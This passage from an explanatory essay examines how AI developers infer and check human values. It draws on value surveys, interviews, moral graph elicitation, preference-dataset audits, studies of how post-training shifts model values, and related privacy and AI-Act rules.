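The Act also bans inferring emotions at work and in education, except for medical or safety reasons. Shops, video platforms and political campaigns may still do it, but emotion recognition there counts as high-risk, which brings extra duties. *Digital Omnibus on AI* explains that an amending law, known as the Digital Omnibus, delays these duties by 16 months, to December 2027. The amending law took effect on 27 July 2026, according to the law firm Cooley. The Act's definition of emotion recognition covers only inferences from biometric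 data, such as faces and voices, so it excludes a system that infers from someone's messages that they are lonely.

The amendment kept the existing bans and added two, neither of which deals with manipulation. The new bans cover AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or intimate images of people without their consent. They apply from 2 December 2026, according to the Slovenian regulator AKOS.

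In November 2025, UNESCO's member states adopted a Recommendation on the Ethics of Neurotechnology, which covers brain data more directly than the AI Act does. It recommends that governments protect mental privacy and freedom of thought, and warns against using neurotechnology to monitor workers. It isn't binding, so companies can legally ignore it unless national law contains the same rules.

Several American states have passed binding laws that mostly extend existing privacy rules to neural data, including Colorado and California in 2024 and Montana and Connecticut in 2025. These laws regulate how companies collect, use and share the data, but barely address how a company may influence someone who has agreed to this. Colorado's law covers neural data only if a company uses it, or intends to use it, to identify people, so it may not apply to a company that only wants to learn what tempts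 its customers.

California's law excludes information that a company infers from non-neural data. It covers a customer's brain activity when a headband records it, but not when software predicts it from the videos they watch.

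## Checking inferred values against surveys, interviews and audits

Developers usually test a trained system on data held out from training. When a system infers values from an archive, this test shows whether it learned the archive, but not whether the archive reflects what people value. In the invented social media example, a program that read every post correctly would estimate support for a view at 78.5% when the true figure was 29%, and the held-out posts would seem to confirm that estimate.

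A better check on inferred values uses evidence whose faults differ from those of the original data. Surveys reach people who never post online. Interviews let people say whether they recognise a value as their own, and auditors look for values in the training data or the finished model. None of these methods is conclusive, but a value inferred from novels is less likely to be peculiar to novels if it also appears in a survey and in interviews.

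### How the World Values Survey samples people

The World Values Survey has covered almost 120 societies. Between 2017 and 2022, 93,728 people in 64 countries answered its seventh wave, according to *Cultural Misalignment in Large Language Models* (2026).

The World Values Survey's rules for an earlier wave required samples to represent all adults in private households, whatever their citizenship or language, with at least 1,200 completed interviews in most countries. WVS Indonesia says that interviewers mainly visit people at home and that samples must cover at least 95% of a country's population. Gallup Korea, the survey's contractor in South Korea, divided the country into eight regions and sampled in two stages to mirror the population, but left out the island of Jeju.

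If 1,200 people are a simple random sample, the margin of error on a yes-or-no question is at most

$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.5 \times 0.5}{1200}} \approx 0.028$$

or about 2.8 percentage points either way. Real samples do somewhat worse because interviewers visit people in clusters. Even so, 1,200 well-chosen people can say more about a country than a million posts by its keenest posters.

The same sample gives imprecise estimates for small groups. A minority that makes up 5% of the country contributes about 60 people, and the margin of error for them is nearly 13 percentage points. *Should LLMs be WEIRD?*, a 2025 paper, describes the survey as representing a country's mainstream views, not all of its views. The sample can also be unrepresentative. New Zealand's researchers collected answers by post and, according to the World Values Survey's notes, expected too many responses from older people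 and too few from younger ones.

### Comparing a model with a country

Researchers put a survey's multiple-choice questions to a model, often telling it which country to answer for, and then compare its answers with those people gave. *Personalization, Personas, and Forecasting in Value Alignment* (2026), for example, put 101 questions to four models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, in seven languages and for 13 countries.

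Comparing inferred values with survey averages can hide how widely people's answers vary. *Cultural Misalignment in Large Language Models* reports a US average of 6.7 on a ten-point question about the importance of God. But 39% of Americans answered 10, so the rest must have averaged about 4.6. A model that always answered 7 for Americans would be close to the average but would match very few of their answers.

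How researchers collect the model's answers also affects the comparison. If a model gives "agree" a probability of 51% and "disagree" 49%, always taking the likelier answer makes the model look unanimous. *On the Credibility of Evaluating LLMs using Survey Questions* (2026) found that this method distorts both the average match and the spread of answers. It also found that models' answers to different questions are related in simpler, more predictable ways than people's are. A model can therefore match a country's answers to each question but combine opinions in ways that few of its citizens would.

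*Accurate in space, unreliable in time* (2026) compared models with survey results from 40 countries, each surveyed at least three times. The models represented countries' values well at a single point in time, but did not reliably represent how those values had changed. Modern models may therefore be unreliable sources on historical moral change. *Aligned but Flattened* (2026) reports a trade-off between matching a culture and keeping the diversity of its views.

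The largest comparison is by Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Have Values?*, who put 242 of the survey's questions to 106 models. They asked each question against 625 invented backgrounds, which varied things such as economic pressure and social hierarchy. They then converted the answers into scores on Schwartz's ten values:

$$v_k = \sum_{q=1}^{242} w_{qk} \sum_{a} P(a \mid q)\,\phi_k(a)$$

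Here $v_k$ is the model's score for value $k$, and $P(a \mid q)$ is how often the model gives answer $a$ to question $q$. The function $\phi_k$ turns an answer into a number. The weight $w_{qk}$ is 1 if the question counts towards the value, −1 if it counts against it, and 0 if it is irrelevant.

Most of the models were further from their closest country than any two countries were from each other. Eleven of 21 representative models also gave less varied answers than the people of any country. Zhang and colleagues conclude that models have a narrow, idealised set of values and can't stand in for human populations in research.

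The second half of that conclusion is well supported, but the distances are hard to interpret. The people surveyed answered as themselves, while the models answered against backgrounds designed to put pressure on them, which could explain some of the gap. The weights also depend on the researchers' judgment about which questions reflect which values. A single person asked the same question 625 times would give less varied answers than a nation's people would, so the narrow range of answers only matters if someone wants one model to represent many people.

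### Free writing and questionnaires

Comparisons of this kind treat questionnaires as the standard, but questionnaires may be poor measures of values themselves. In a 2015 study, Boyd, Wilson and colleagues, in *Values in Words*, tested one against people's own writing. In 2014 they had 767 online workers do three tasks in random order:

- write for at least six minutes about the values that guide their lives
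- write for at least six minutes about everything they had done in the past week
- rate the 57 items of Schwartz's questionnaire for importance.

Software grouped words that tended to occur together into 16 themes for the essays on values and 27 for the essays on behaviour. A person's score for a theme was the share of their words that belonged to it. The questionnaire's ten values correlated noticeably with six of the 27 behaviour themes, while the themes from the values essays correlated noticeably with 14.

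A questionnaire can miss values that appear in a person's writing. One participant wrote an essay about working hard, earning money honestly and staying positive. Words about work made up 4.76% of the essay, compared with an average of 1.10%, but the same person's questionnaire scores gave no sign of a particularly strong or coherent set of values.

Free writing's advantage is real but small. Boyd and colleagues counted any relationship that explained at least 1% of the variation, which corresponds to a correlation of only 0.1. Free writing also had more chances to produce such relationships, with 16 themes compared with ten values. Chance alone would produce about two such correlations among the 432 pairs of themes, so it can't explain the whole difference.

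A more serious problem is that nobody observed the behaviour. People who like to write about church may mention it when describing both their values and their week, even if they go no more often than anyone else. The essays on behaviour agreed closely with answers to fixed questions about recent activities, but those answers were self-reports too.

The researchers repeated the analysis on status updates from 130,828 Facebook users, 1,260 of whom had taken the questionnaire. Free writing was again related to more behaviour themes than the questionnaire was, but this time the values and the behaviour both came from the same posts. The researchers removed words that appeared in both sets of themes, though a person's general writing style could still link the two.

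The evidence in *Values in Words* that questionnaires leave things out is stronger than its evidence that free writing predicts conduct. So when a value-learning model doesn't match a questionnaire, it doesn't always mean the model is wrong.

### Asking people about a hard case

Survey respondents all get the same questions, with no follow-up on their answers. In *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?*, Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman (2024) instead had a chatbot interview people about a specific dilemma, then asked them to compare the values that emerged. They call this method moral graph elicitation.

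In one definition, a value is something a person attends to when choosing, because attending to it is part of living well. Someone choosing a restaurant for a reunion with a close friend may look for one that is open and quiet enough for an intimate talk. Looking for quiet reflects a value, while being open is just a practical requirement.

The method works as follows.

1. A participant picks a question that someone might ask a chatbot. In the trial, one came from a Christian girl considering an abortion, one from a parent whose son wouldn't do his homework, and one from a user asking what weapons the January 6 rioters used.
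2. GPT-4 asks what the chatbot should consider in its reply. If the participant answers with a slogan, such as "Abortion is murder", it asks about choices they have made themselves, or about someone they admire.
3. GPT-4 writes a "values card", a short list of things to pay attention to, and the participant edits it until it seems right. One card in the trial was about helping the girl find people in her life with more experience.
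4. GPT-4 writes stories about people who move from one value to another. Participants read three of them and say whether the person became wiser.
5. If most participants agree, the researchers draw an arrow from the first value to the second. The arrow applies only in a certain context, such as advising someone in distress.

The researchers rank the values in the resulting graph with PageRank, the method Google developed to rank web pages. A value scores highly if arrows lead to it from other high-scoring values. If participants judge $A$ wiser than $B$, and $D$ wiser than $A$, counting arrows gives $A$ and $D$ one each. PageRank, with its usual settings, gives $D$ about 47% of the total score, $A$ 34% and $B$ 18%, because the arrow to $A$ also raises $D$'s score.

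Klingefjord and colleagues tried this with 500 people chosen to represent Americans by age, sex and political affiliation. Each person typically took 15 minutes, and together they produced 85 values and 100 arrows. Of the participants, 89.1% felt that the process had represented them well, and 89% thought their own value had been placed fairly. Both figures include people whose value others had judged less wise.

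The ranking may also favor values held by people with relevant experience, without anyone choosing experts. In 60 conversations about the abortion question, participants mentioned having had or considered an abortion. The most common value among these participants, "informed autonomy", rose to the top of the PageRank ranking as more people took part, while it fell slightly in the ranking by direct votes. The result is encouraging but concerns only one value on one question.

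The biggest weakness is that GPT-4 conducts the interviews, writes the cards and writes the stories. Each story is meant to present the change as a gain in wisdom, so a vote may partly reflect how well the story is told. The researchers acknowledge this risk. They could measure it by showing some participants an equally good story about the reverse change. If majorities called both changes wise, the arrow would be weak evidence that one value is wiser than the other.

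Participants endorsed cards written for other questions (38.3% of the time) about as often as cards written for their own (38.2%). The researchers take this as evidence that the values apply to new situations. It could also mean that the cards are agreeable enough to suit almost anything, which would undermine the claim that they give precise guidance.

The researchers left out conflicts they couldn't resolve, about 4% of cases. They had not yet trained a model on the graph, and they don't know whether the method would work in Nigeria or China. Participants' approval isn't conclusive either, since people also approve of flattery. But participants could see and correct the values attributed to them, which people can't do when their values are inferred from an archive.

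### Whose values, in which contexts, by which signals

Yao, Hwang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Whose Values, Which Contexts, and What Signals?* that developers should answer the title's three questions before comparing a model with a culture. They built the Re3Culture dataset with more than 700 people from China, Japan, South Korea and Singapore.

Each participant filled in a standard questionnaire on Schwartz's values. They then chose realistic situations they thought would reveal their culture's values, ranked the values that mattered in each, and wrote a response. They did this both for themselves and as they believed their community expected.

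The researchers found that values taken from another culture, or from only one part of a culture, can't represent that culture as a whole. The average difference between demographic groups within a culture (0.306) was nearly as large as the average difference between cultures (0.354). Language models told to play members of a culture came closer to adults under 45 than to older people. They also matched people's own values less closely than they matched what people thought their community expected.

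Yao and colleagues tested whether a person's questionnaire answers could predict which of two values that person would put first in a particular situation. The predictions were right about 53% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The order of values also changed with the topic, with conformity ranking above self-direction on law and justice but far below it on personal life choices.

The 53% figure probably understates what questionnaires can do. The researchers chose situations in which several orderings of values seemed reasonable, which is where general priorities help least. They also used a language model to match the values participants selected to Schwartz's ten, and errors in that step would push the figure towards 50%. Still, the result is a strong reason not to use a general profile to decide what somebody would want in a hard case.

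The question about signals concerns the comparisons used in preference training. The researchers used existing conversations between people and chatbots about values or controversial subjects, in which the people had picked the reply they preferred and explained why.

| Reason given | Share of explanations |
|---|---|
| Helpfulness | 55.7% |
| Factual accuracy | 29.5% |
| Fluency | 17.4% |
| Diversity | 11.7% |
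| Agreement with values | 11.4% |

People could give more than one reason for preferring a reply. They didn't mention values steadily more often as the difference between the values in the two replies grew. Some may have been influenced by values without saying so, but a developer who treats every preferred reply as a statement of values will mostly be measuring something other than values.

Two people can give the same answer based on different values. A participant from Singapore and one from China both wanted to hold media companies responsible for spreading misinformation, but the first cared about accuracy and the second about public safety and social order. They would probably disagree about a true story that might cause a riot.

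Yao and colleagues recommend asking people to rank their values for each situation. An AI judge rated 95.3% of participants' responses as consistent with their ranked values, and 84.5% when the researchers swapped the top two. The order of the values therefore told the researchers something about the responses, though less than the choice of values did.

### Auditing the training data

If people's preferences mix values with much else, the datasets that developers already use are worth examining. For *Value Imprint* (Obi, Pant and colleagues, 2024), five researchers assigned one of seven values to each of 6,501 examples from a popular collection published by Anthropic, after agreeing closely in a trial on 200 examples. The team then trained a classifier on these labels and applied it to the whole collection and to two others, OpenAI's WebGPT Comparisons and Alpaca GPT-4. People who checked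 500 of the classifier's labels judged 84% correct.

| Value | Labelled by hand | Anthropic, preferred | Anthropic, rejected | WebGPT | Alpaca GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Information seeking | 37.0% | 31.7% | 31.8% | 5.7% | 26.5% |
| Wisdom and knowledge | 30.8% | 33.8% | 33.7% | 78.2% | 66.6% |
| Justice and rights | 3.1% | 1.8% | 1.8% | 0.04% | 0.2% |

Obi and colleagues conclude that these datasets favour useful information and neglect justice, well-being and empathy. In WebGPT, only about eight of nearly 20,000 examples (0.04%) concern rights, too few to teach a model much about them.

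However, the labels mostly describe what a conversation is about. A request for the nearest place to get a flu vaccination counts as "information seeking", which is closer to a passing want than a lasting standard. Preference training learns from the difference between the preferred and rejected replies, and the table shows almost no difference between them. The annotators may not have favoured any of the seven values. But the classifier may also have often labelled the same text twice, because it read at most 128 word-pieces (roughly 100 words) of each example and the two versions of a conversation differ only in the last reply.

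Reading individual examples was more revealing. In one, a user asked how to make society less beneficial to women, and the preferred reply suggested redefining the word "woman" and offered "Wombo" as a replacement. Training on this example would reward a model for going along with the request. Auditors can find and remove such examples regardless of how the percentages are interpreted.

Outsiders can audit only the data that developers release. *Decoding Alignment* (Chalkidis, 2025) examined public documents on six model families from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Alibaba. The documents often left unclear who had decided what the models should aim for. They rarely explained which aim should take priority when two conflicted, and gave little information about how the companies chose annotators or how annotators' backgrounds might affect the data.

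### Which leanings later training can change

An audit of the finished model avoids some of these gaps and can also show whether a developer could correct any problems it finds. Zhang and colleagues tested how easily they could shift each of Schwartz's ten values in small versions of Llama 3.2 and Qwen 2.5. For each of the 20 cases, they recorded which method worked well enough with the fewest resources.

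| Method needed | Cases |
|---|---|
| A prompt | 12 |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 2 |
| Further training | 5 |
| New pretraining | 1 |

In the last case, the paper describes tradition in the Qwen model as locked by pretraining, but the evidence is thin. Further training shifted the score by 0.227, which fell short of the paper's threshold, while a shift of 0.263 elsewhere was enough. The paper infers the lock from the failure of the four methods it tested, none of which was new pretraining. It also contradicts itself about power, which its table lists as needing further training in Qwen, although its text reports that a prompt nearly doubled the score.

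When the researchers tested their classification on a second dataset, it held in 14 of the 20 cases (70%). But a prompt was enough in 17 of the 20, so always predicting that a prompt would be enough would have been right 85% of the time. It is therefore too early to say that pretraining fixes particular values.

Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer (2026) provide better evidence in *What Is Lost in Post-Training?* that training can move a model's values a long way. They trained versions of GPT-4.1 mini, Llama 3.1 and Gemma 4 to take one side in everyday dilemmas with two reasonable answers, such as one that favours the individual and one that favours the group. Early in training, the models chose that side on nearly all new questions, including those on topics not covered in training. This worked in both directions on all six cultural dimensions tested.

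The training also made the models steadily worse at answering from the other side when the researchers explicitly asked them to. This was mostly because the models could no longer tell which answer matched the requested view, not because they refused. Dierking and colleagues restored much of this ability by training the models to recognise which answer expressed which view, and the models mostly kept their new leaning.

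Ordinary preference training can create such a one-sided model from a small majority. For two answers $A$ and $B$, the formula that Dierking and colleagues use implies

$$\frac{P(A)}{P(B)} = \frac{P_0(A)}{P_0(B)} \times e^{c\,g}$$

where $P_0$ is the model's probability before training, $P$ is its probability afterwards, $g$ is the difference in reward, and $c$ is how hard training pushes. Suppose that 55% of annotators prefer $A$ and that the model starts out evenly split. A standard reward model turns this majority into a difference of $\ln(55/45) \approx 0.2$. With $c = 1$, the trained model picks $A$ 55% of the time, just as people do. With $c = 10$ it picks $A$ 88% of the time, and with $c = 20$ about 98%.

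An auditor should ask a model for its own answer and also ask it to argue for the other side, because a model that leans one way by default can still serve people who disagree with it if it understands their view. Dierking and colleagues also propose letting the developer choose how often each view should appear, and penalising the model for straying from those proportions.

### Actual values or aspirations

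Many comparisons between models and surveys count a closer match as a better result, which assumes that a model should copy the survey's proportions. Nikita Kazeev and Bui Nhat Huyen Phan reject this assumption in a June 2026 paper, *Position: Align AI to Our Aspirations, Not Our Flaws*, pointing out that many widespread values are harmful and that an AI system that reproduces them will help keep them in place.

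Physical punishment is one example. UNICEF estimates that about 80% of children aged 2 to 14 experience violent discipline in a given month, while about 30% of adults believe that raising a child properly requires physical punishment. The gap suggests that many parents hit their children without thinking it necessary. A system that inferred these parents' values from their conduct would be wrong by their own account, because their stated beliefs distinguish how they act from how they aspire to act.

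About nine in ten people surveyed in Iraq, Jordan, Lebanon and Egypt said that it was common to get a job through personal connections. This is a descriptive norm, which is weaker evidence of approval because those who report it may resent it. Better evidence of approval is that fewer than half of respondents in Iraq and Lebanon said that taking a bribe at work is never justifiable.

Kazeev and Phan propose minimum standards that no local preference can override. An AI system should aim to solve the user's problem competently while staying factually accurate, honest and lawful. It could write a persuasive sales pitch, for example, but not invent a customer's testimonial. Beyond these standards, it should adapt to people. Its career advice to someone who puts family first should differ from its advice to someone who puts independence first.

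The main objection is that someone must decide which values are aspirations and which are flaws. Kazeev and Phan answer that each part of the floor (accuracy, competence, honesty and lawfulness) can be tested without relying on anyone's preferences. Accuracy is tested against reality, competence by results, honesty by comparison with what the model itself treats as likely, and lawfulness by whether rules apply predictably to everyone.

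This is a good answer for accuracy and honesty, which most people say they want from an AI system anyway, but it doesn't cover all the values Kazeev and Phan want to exclude. They note that 67 countries criminalise consensual sex between people of the same sex. A chatbot in one of those countries could state the law accurately, say honestly that most people there support it, and advise a young gay man to obey it. None of this clearly breaks the four rules, and lawfulness even seems to support it. Kazeev and Phan say they are defending predictable rules and not every statute, but then they need a standard other than predictability to identify unjust statutes.

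People also disagree about which values are flaws. More data about them won't settle the question, just as it won't in the case of the person who gives up a career for a religious order.

Kazeev and Phan accept that their floor comes from a particular tradition, and they want developers to publish it, explain it and let affected people challenge it. That is better than leaving the choice to whichever annotators a company hires. Under the moral graph, participants would go further and judge which values are wiser. Kazeev and Phan object to negotiated standards because people who hold values below the floor could write them into the result, and the same objection would apply to the moral graph. A developer that accepts this objection will sometimes overrule the people it consulted, and it ought to tell them when and why.
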